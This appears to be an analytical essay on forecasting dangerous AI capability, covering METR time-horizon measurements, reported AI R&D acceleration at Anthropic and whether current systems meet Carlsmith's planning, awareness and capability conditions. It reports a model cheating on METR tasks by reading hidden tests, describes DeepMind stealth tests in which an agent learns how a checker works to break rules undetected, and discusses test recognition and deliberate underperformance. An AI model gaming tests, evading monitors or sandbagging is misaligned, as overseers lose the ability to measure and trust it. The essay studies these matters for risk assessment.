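Time Horizon 1.1 expanded METR's task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR compared the doubling times under the old and new suites.

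| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite made the recent trend look faster because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5. But the starting date affects the trend more than the suite does. Under Time Horizon 1.1, fitting the trend to models since 2024 gives a doubling time less than half as long as starting in 2019.

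In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many long tasks that the agent fails. Its suite had few of these left for Opus 4.6, so the interval is wide. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

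Cheating then made measurement even harder. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the final tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Finding a way to read hidden tests takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these cheating attempts.

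METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models that bears on how far AI could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites coverage in The Information and reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

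A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is faster than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. The update is therefore weak evidence that growth sped up again during 2026. Anyone who compares 3.6 months with the seven months of March 2025 will see progress doubling in speed, but most of that difference was already present in the January 2026 data for recent models. (Some news reports of the update give about four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. That is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.)

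### Tasks that require judgement

A program could check every answer in the task suites METR used up to mid-2026. Such tasks are also easy to train on, because reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. This method has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

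The November update therefore included two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

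The evaluation designs were getting better, though. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently, a design could meet METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would want to use. The ratings are also too coarse to give a doubling time to compare with the one for coding tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

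Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar limit. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, which gives models no external tools. But that benchmark has only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

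How much this matters for premise 1 depends on which abilities an AI system needs to reach Carlsmith's threshold. Some of his examples, such as hacking and much of engineering, give quick and clear feedback, but business, military and political strategy mostly don't. If hacking and engineering are enough, the fast trend on checkable tasks is roughly the right one for estimating when systems will reach the threshold. If good strategic judgement is also needed, the timing could depend on the slower and less certain progress on the other tasks.

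### Inside one company

METR's horizon chart covers public models, but AI companies use stronger ones internally before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave METR data on the stages of training, computing power, internal models' benchmark scores and the effect of AI on the company's research. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed staff.

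The main measure in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

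Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the finding slightly differently. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She says the comparison period is the previous twelve months. She argues that several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI is probably the "large majority" of the reason it has lasted.

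If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if each used to supply half the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

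Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and uses a standard economic formula in which output depends on the square root of each. With computation fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

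Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is only modest support, because people are not very good at measuring how much time a tool saves them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out METR's study of 57 software developers partly because METR considered the developers' time reports unreliable.

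Outsiders can check little of the assessment. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other AI developers. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing the continued acceleration. METR was allowed to disclose when its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it did. It also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Anyone who accepts the twofold figure is therefore relying largely on METR's judgement.

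Even the published graph can be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change in the rate of progress. That reading is hard to reconcile with the scores of internal models. dprkay (2026) replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

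The difference matters when a premise includes a date. A single jump brings every arrival date forward by a fixed amount, while a lasting doubling of pace halves the waiting times. In the earlier example, the lasting doubling raised forecaster B's 2070 estimate far more. If the pace doubled for one year and then returned to the old rate, the capabilities would arrive only about a year earlier. Most of the effect on a long-range forecast therefore depends on whether the faster pace continues, which METR could not measure in October 2026.

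### How accurate are the horizons?

The most obvious weakness of Time Horizon 1.1 is its shortage of long tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR has human timings for only five, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

Some errors make the human times too long, and others make them too short. METR thinks its figures are probably too long, because the people it pays know much less about each task than someone doing the same work in their usual job. Leaving out failed attempts shortens the figures, because the people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up. Noise in the estimates also means that the times for the longest tasks tend to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

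Alexander Barry examined these problems for METR in March 2026 and estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Barry then tried changes to the analysis, and the table shows roughly how they would affect the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
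| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | as low as 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the published tasks, although the last row might suggest that it had. Most of the drop comes from four machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Barry considers those scores legitimate and thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

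The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to allow for those failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

An error in METR's procedure had a similar effect. The procedure penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made all the curves a little too shallow. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

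These errors matter less for the question of pace than they might seem to. If the right figure for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours 11 minutes, METR's published figure would be too high by about three quarters of a doubling, or a little over three months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The full interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers only about 16 months of progress at the same rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the doubling time by including the uncertainty in the human times and the failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not affect how quickly they double.

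ErnestScribbler says METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though the public data can't show whether it did. If it did, their speed would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian raise the separate problem that one doubling may be much harder to achieve than another. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and let the relationship between time and difficulty bend to fit the data.

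They found that the relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard AI agents find it is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, agents find a task that takes a person half an hour only slightly harder than one that takes a couple of minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new version was also better than METR's approach at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to, on all 12 measures they used.

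The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It leaves the general trend in place, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons, so the flat stretch can't have produced the steady climb.

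Their result is more of a problem for extending the trend to tasks that take weeks or months. Difficulty could level off again at those lengths, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little change in underlying ability. Difficulty could also rise steeply, and horizons would stall while ability kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line as the present ones.

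Lewis (2026) takes the criticism further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. If so, the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" is true only of a particular measure, and another equally good measure might rise in a straight line.

Forecasting premise 1 requires estimating where on the scale an APS system would be and how long models will take to get there, but it doesn't strictly require units of constant size. Time horizons provide evidence about how long models will take to reach a given point, but very little about which point an APS system would be at, because the test doesn't cover strategic awareness and success at well-specified tasks is only one aspect of advanced capability. Turning a doubling time into an arrival date therefore requires a further assumption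 about how far models have to go.

### Why a measured pace bears first on timing

Doubling times and changes in an index measure speed, so they bear mainly on the conditional timing, G(Y). Suppose a forecaster expected horizons to double every seven months and now accepts a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the number of doublings still needed is unchanged and the pace continues, the expected wait is about half as long.

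The same measurements contain little information about whether progress will eventually stop. METR considered fitting a curve that levels off, but rejected it because the data show no sign of slowing. METR also notes that the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

If horizons follow a logistic curve and the best models are now at 40 hours, a ceiling of 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, would make current growth only 1% slower than with no ceiling. A ceiling of 400 hours, ten times the present level, would make the current doubling time about 11% longer. That is smaller than the difference between METR's two suites for models since 2023, so nobody could be confident of detecting it.

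METR's data therefore give a forecaster good reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, if they arrive at all. But like the leukaemia trial cut off after one year, the data leave π, the probability that the capabilities ever arrive, largely undetermined.

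## Have existing systems already met part or all of the premise?

Today's AI systems may already meet parts of Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS). If today's systems already have one of these properties, there is no longer any question of whether or when it will arrive.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave planning 90%, strategic awareness 90% and advanced capability 80%, and treated the three as independent, for a combined estimate of about 65% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65). If AI systems now have planning and strategic awareness, the estimate rises to 80%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about advanced capability. But the three properties are probably not independent. A forecaster who reached 65% but always expected planning and strategic awareness to come well before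 advanced capability would stay at 65%, because all 35 points of doubt were about advanced capability.

### Agentic planning

Read literally, Carlsmith's planning condition had already been met when he wrote it, since he counts the game-playing program MuZero as a planner. He was doubtful about broader systems, and in 2021 he thought that existing AI systems didn't plan in this sense, lacked strategic awareness, or both. The important question in 2026 is whether systems with broad knowledge make and carry out plans in settings messier than a board game.

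A software project from May 2026 suggests that existing AI systems have already met at least part of the premise. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

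Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the discussion up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, which a programmer can leave unstated in Zig but often has to spell out in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at this stage, but later rounds of work got it to compile and then to pass Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks.

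The agents coordinated badly at first. Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a copy of the code were using commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule to the instructions against those commands.

Sumner has an interest in the project looking good, but there is some outside confirmation of Sumner's statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found Bun version 1.4.0 in a personal copy of Claude Code when the latest public release was 1.3.14, and considered this convincing evidence.

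It is less clear how much of the planning the agents did, and a sceptic could reasonably say that they carried out a human plan. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, and describes these as the only two big questions. For most of the 11 days, Sumner also read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong.

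In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left much more of the research to the agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and processors for experiments. It had to choose its own hypotheses, set its own timetable and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it.

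The agents were worse at keeping to a plan over several days. One set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, got some positive results from the first after five hours, and ignored the other two. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it.

Existing systems meet Carlsmith's planning condition even when their plans are bad, because the condition requires only that treating a system as a planner predicts what it does. Someone who treated these agents as planners could predict that they would respond to a failing test or a crashing machine by looking for the cause and trying to remove it.

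### What situational-awareness tests ask

Strategic awareness is harder to assess because the available tests measure situational awareness instead. In early tests, models answered questions about their own architecture and training, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the results as inconclusive.

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, presented in *Me, Myself, and AI*. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some ask a model to recognise text it wrote or predict its own behaviour. Others ask whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user, or give an instruction that a model can follow only if it knows what it is. Another survey, *AI Awareness* (2025), reports that leading models such as Claude 3 Opus beat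 random guessing by large margins and were getting closer to expert humans. However, Laine and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was still far from the human baseline on some tasks.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and people scored 92%.

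Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also appeared to differ between most tests and real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a model's awareness of being tested makes tests of its motives harder to trust.

All of these results are about what a model knows or can recognise. Google DeepMind uses eleven challenges that a model can pass only by acting on such knowledge. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one called Max Tokens. An agent gets a task that needs a long answer, but a setting in its own configuration file severely limits how much it can write at a time. To succeed, the agent has to notice the limit and change the file.

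Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges in November 2025. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on Max Tokens and two other challenges that no model had solved consistently before, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Its results on the rest were uneven, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold, the level at which Google DeepMind would investigate whether a model had become dangerous.

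### How far this is from strategic awareness

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, which is much narrower than Carlsmith's concern with power over people and the wider world. A system could also understand governments and companies very well but fail to meet DeepMind's definition because it cannot identify which model it is or recognise a test.

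Max Tokens partly resembles Carlsmith's question about computing power, because the agent works out what would happen if it had more of a resource and then gets more of it. Google DeepMind's separate tests of stealth, the ability to get around oversight, come close to his other question, about resisting human control. In one, an agent answers customer-support requests and can work faster by breaking rules, but another system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To get the best score, the agent must understand how the checks work and break rules accordingly. Gemini 3 Pro solved only one of the four stealth challenges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly.

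Scores on these challenges can mislead in both directions. In an easier version of Max Tokens that Google DeepMind left out of its results, Gemini 3 Pro was told to edit the file and reasoned that this was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". A model that treats an obstacle as a test may not look for extra resources when nobody seems to want it to. A model could also recognise a test and hide its abilities, which would make a low score weak evidence that it lacks them. Google DeepMind checked Gemini 3 Pro for deliberate underperformance and found none.

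None of these tests includes Carlsmith's two sample questions. Current models can almost certainly meet his standard of answering them about as well as most people can, because the answers require only general knowledge about computers and institutions. But Carlsmith also requires that a system use this knowledge when it plans, and the direct evidence for that comes from tests with configuration files and simulated help desks. In 2021 a game program could plan and a language model had the knowledge, but no single system had both abilities. Now the same model has both, so it would be surprising if it used none of the knowledge when planning. This condition is probably met too, though less certainly than the planning condition.

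### Beating the best humans at some tasks

The remaining condition is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. "Some set" is a weak requirement, and AI systems clearly outperform the best humans on some tasks.

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison, because proving a long-open problem means doing something no human had managed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof as part of *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians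 had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' contribution was to turn a known argument into a form that a computer could check.

Some results also cover the kinds of task that Carlsmith names. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on five engineering problems from machine-learning research, scored so that a human expert's solution gets 1, and the model averaged 1.27. One problem was to speed up a program that took 300 seconds. The human solution took 94 seconds and the model's took 47. This is good evidence that AI can beat a skilled person's solution, but the best humans might also have beaten that solution.

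Carlsmith's list also includes persuasion and hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at changing people's beliefs than a comparison method without AI, multiplying the odds by up to 3.6, but Google DeepMind did not compare it with the best human persuaders. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it has released, but this does not directly show how they compare with the best human hackers.

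### Doing the whole job

Carlsmith adds that a system should more or less fully automate the tasks in question. This makes it much harder to say that AI has met the condition, because a job may still need a human even if the human does little of it. AI research is the best-studied case.

*Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI systems have become good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development. It notes that engineers increasingly use AI to write tests and check code as well as to write the code, which speeds up everyone involved. This does not meet Carlsmith's standard, because people still choose the problems and judge the results.

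Two attempts were made later in 2026 to test the missing part directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI, which published the results, used models that had never seen the paper on this technique and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of processor time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Owen and Bye also warn that AI will claim it can automate the research when it can't.

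Carlsmith's comparison is with the best humans, so a published success like the human technique is a fair standard. A low score doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher, though, because most human researchers who spent the same effort on the problem would probably not have found anything as good.

Kirgis and colleagues had the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers grade the agents' attempts as if reviewing for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one attempt received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, though the graders found a few minor results interesting. The agents did most of the practical work well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, obtained feedback by email and over the web, and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix one software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

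The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with promising ideas, much like the authors' own first approaches, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap".

The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. An agent's own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept going in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better researchers quickly. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise quality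 or reject everything.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, who follow AI closely, to predict the results. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents didn't get stuck and could already do this part of the job.

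Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the attempts, and had themselves answered the same questions in a different way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and found nearly all the same faults. Similarly, METR found no model's evaluation designs useful on Kinniment and colleagues' tasks that require judgement.

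Models also fall short on work outside research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index.

Full automation also covers more work than any of these experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after a US government database of occupations, divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. An AI system could score well on most of these tasks and still leave a company dependent on people for the rest.

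How much the rest matters is disputed. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steady improvement on well-defined measures. AI research may be closer to full automation than the two rejected papers suggest if most progress is the steady kind, where agents already do very well, but it may be further away if progress depends on occasional new ideas.

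Failures also go out of date, because they apply only to the models and methods tested. One success is enough to meet a condition for good, since Premise 1 is true as soon as someone could build the right system. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 for their main experiments and already planned to repeat them with newer models. Their results are good evidence that AI had not fully automated research by mid-2026, and weaker evidence about the end of the year.

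### How much power is significant?

Even full automation of a task doesn't meet the premise unless doing that task well gives significant power. Proving a conjecture about waves brings prestige and may eventually lead to useful technology, but it gives nobody much control. Mathematics can give power more directly when other people's security depends on a problem being hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm that one of its models had found for some of the problems behind newer encryption methods. A panel of cryptographers found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the current US standards. If it had, few people would doubt that this kind of mathematics gives significant power.

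The phrase "in today's world" also makes the condition ambiguous. Carlsmith notes that the link between skill and power can change dramatically as society and technology change. An AI system that could outdo every human hacker would have been very powerful against the defences of 2021, but would be less powerful against defenders with equally good AI systems. So the same system could meet the condition if "today" means 2021 and fail it if "today" means the year someone builds it.

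One way to settle such cases is by the condition's purpose. Carlsmith wanted it to pick out systems capable enough that any attempts they made to gain power would, together, be worth taking seriously as a possible route to the disempowerment of nearly all humans. People disagree about whether the systems of 2026 qualify. In November 2025, Google DeepMind considered severe harm from Gemini 3 Pro's occasional deception very unlikely, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A risk that a developer calls low can still be worth taking seriously, so neither company's assessment rules out that these systems qualify.

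### Three readings of the premise

The dispute over advanced capability is therefore partly about what AI can do and partly about what the words mean. The table lists three interpretations. The last column gives invented probabilities for a single imaginary forecaster.

| Reading of "advanced capability" | Met by late 2026? | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: AI beats the best humans at some tasks that matter for power, even if people still direct the work | Yes, on a generous view of which tasks matter | 100% |
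| Middle: AI does all the work in at least one field that gives significant power, such as AI research | Not in AI research, on the evidence from mid-2026 | 85% |
| Strict: AI does nearly every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No | 60% |

Any system that meets the strict reading also meets the other two, so the probabilities can only fall from top to bottom. This forecaster's answer to "Will premise 1 come true?" ranges over 40 points depending on the reading, with no change in the forecaster's view of AI's future.

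People who don't choose a reading can end up mixing them. Suppose the same forecaster starts out 90% sure that Carlsmith meant the strict reading and 10% sure that he meant the weak one. The probability of the premise is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60%, or 64%. After a year of impressive headlines, the forecaster finds the weak reading more natural and raises its weight to 40%. The probability rises 12 points to 76%, although the forecaster still expects the same things to happen on the same dates.

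On the weak reading, existing systems already have planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability, so premise 1 is true today and no later test score can change its probability. But Carlsmith asked readers to remember, when assigning the overall probabilities, that some systems meeting his condition might pose little threat. Anyone who adopts the weak reading therefore has to ask whether the credences for the later premises still make sense for systems as limited as those of 2026.

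The strict reading is close to the more precise threshold Carlsmith preferred, which is that machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Under this reading, the premise is plainly false so far. Hong's results alone show that the best public models can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff. When AI will meet the threshold, and whether it ever will, are therefore still open questions, and measured progress can still change the forecast.

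Survey answers show that the date is uncertain and depends heavily on the question's wording, even under a strict reading of the premise. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reported the survey, gives that date for AI doing every task, not every job. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2116. The two dates fall 23 years before and 46 years after Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

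The strict reading has a drawback too, since Carlsmith did not think AI would have to meet it before the dangers he describes could arise. A system that can do all the work of AI research or hacking, but is very bad at plumbing and diplomacy, would fail the strict test and might still be able to gain a great deal of power. The middle reading is probably the most useful for estimating risk, because it excludes systems that still need people to direct them but doesn't require AI to master every remaining human job.

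## Do rising scores make "never" less likely?

On the middle and strict readings of premise 1, APS systems don't exist yet, and they may never become possible. The shape of METR's curve can't show whether progress will stop before they do, because growth towards a distant ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one. The level that models have reached is better evidence. A model with a 40-hour horizon rules out a 10-hour ceiling, so a forecaster who gave that ceiling some probability has to move it to higher ceilings or to no ceiling.

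### Ceilings that models have already passed

Suppose the premise requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and each doubling of the horizon has a 5% chance of being the last (both numbers are invented). Getting from 1 hour to 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings, so when the best models are at 1 hour, the chance that models will ever reach 2,000 hours is 0.95 to the power 11, or about 57%. When the best models are at 40 hours, only about 5.6 doublings remain, and the chance is about 75%.

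The increase comes from ruling out futures in which progress stops early. Of 1,000 futures that look possible when models are at 1 hour, progress stops before 40 hours in 239, stops between 40 and 2,000 hours in 191, and reaches 2,000 hours in 570. A 40-hour score rules out the first 239, so models reach 2,000 hours in 570 of the remaining 761. Models were certain to reach 40 hours at some point if they will eventually reach 2,000, and had a 44% chance (191 out of 430) if they won't, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.2.

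The forecaster would get the same 75% whether models took two years or twenty to go from 1 hour to 40, because the calculation doesn't use speed. In the formula F = πG, passing a ceiling raises π, and the time it took affects G.

The size of the increase depends on how much the forecaster doubted progress to begin with.

| Chance that each doubling is the last | Chance of reaching 2,000 hours, starting from 1 hour | Starting from 40 hours |
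|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 94% |
| 5% | 57% | 75% |
| 10% | 31% | 55% |
| 20% | 9% | 28% |

A forecaster who can't choose between these rows should update more, because every successful doubling is also evidence for the more optimistic rows. A forecaster split evenly between the 5% and 20% rows starts by giving models a 33% chance of reaching 2,000 hours. Once models reach 40 hours, that forecaster should give the 5% row a weight of 71% and raise the overall chance to 62%.

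The table spreads the risk evenly over the doublings, but a sceptic need not accept that. Suppose a forecaster thinks each doubling below 40 hours has only a 1% chance of being the last, and each one above has an 8.6% chance. This forecaster also starts at 57%, but the same 40-hour score raises the estimate only to 60%, because the obstacles this forecaster worries about are all still ahead.

Nguyen and Fithian's finding that some doublings are much easier than others somewhat supports treating them unequally. But a sceptic has to say where the obstacle is and not move it later. Someone who expected progress to stop at a few hours, and now expects it to stop at a few hundred, has already made one wrong prediction and should be less confident in the next.

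### Nobody knows where the finishing line is

The figure of 2,000 hours is a guess, and there may be no correct figure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it over its human software engineers. The three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose original model used METR's time horizons to predict the date. They now say a huge weakness of this method is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon does.

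An agent that succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, even if it were only modestly better than an agent with a horizon of several months. To become infinite, horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement about how much to expect this, which they say can lead to vastly different predictions.

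The ceiling argument runs into difficulty if no finite score marks the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because "5.6 doublings remain" would then be meaningless. Models would still have passed the same ceilings, but nobody could say what share of the total distance they had covered.

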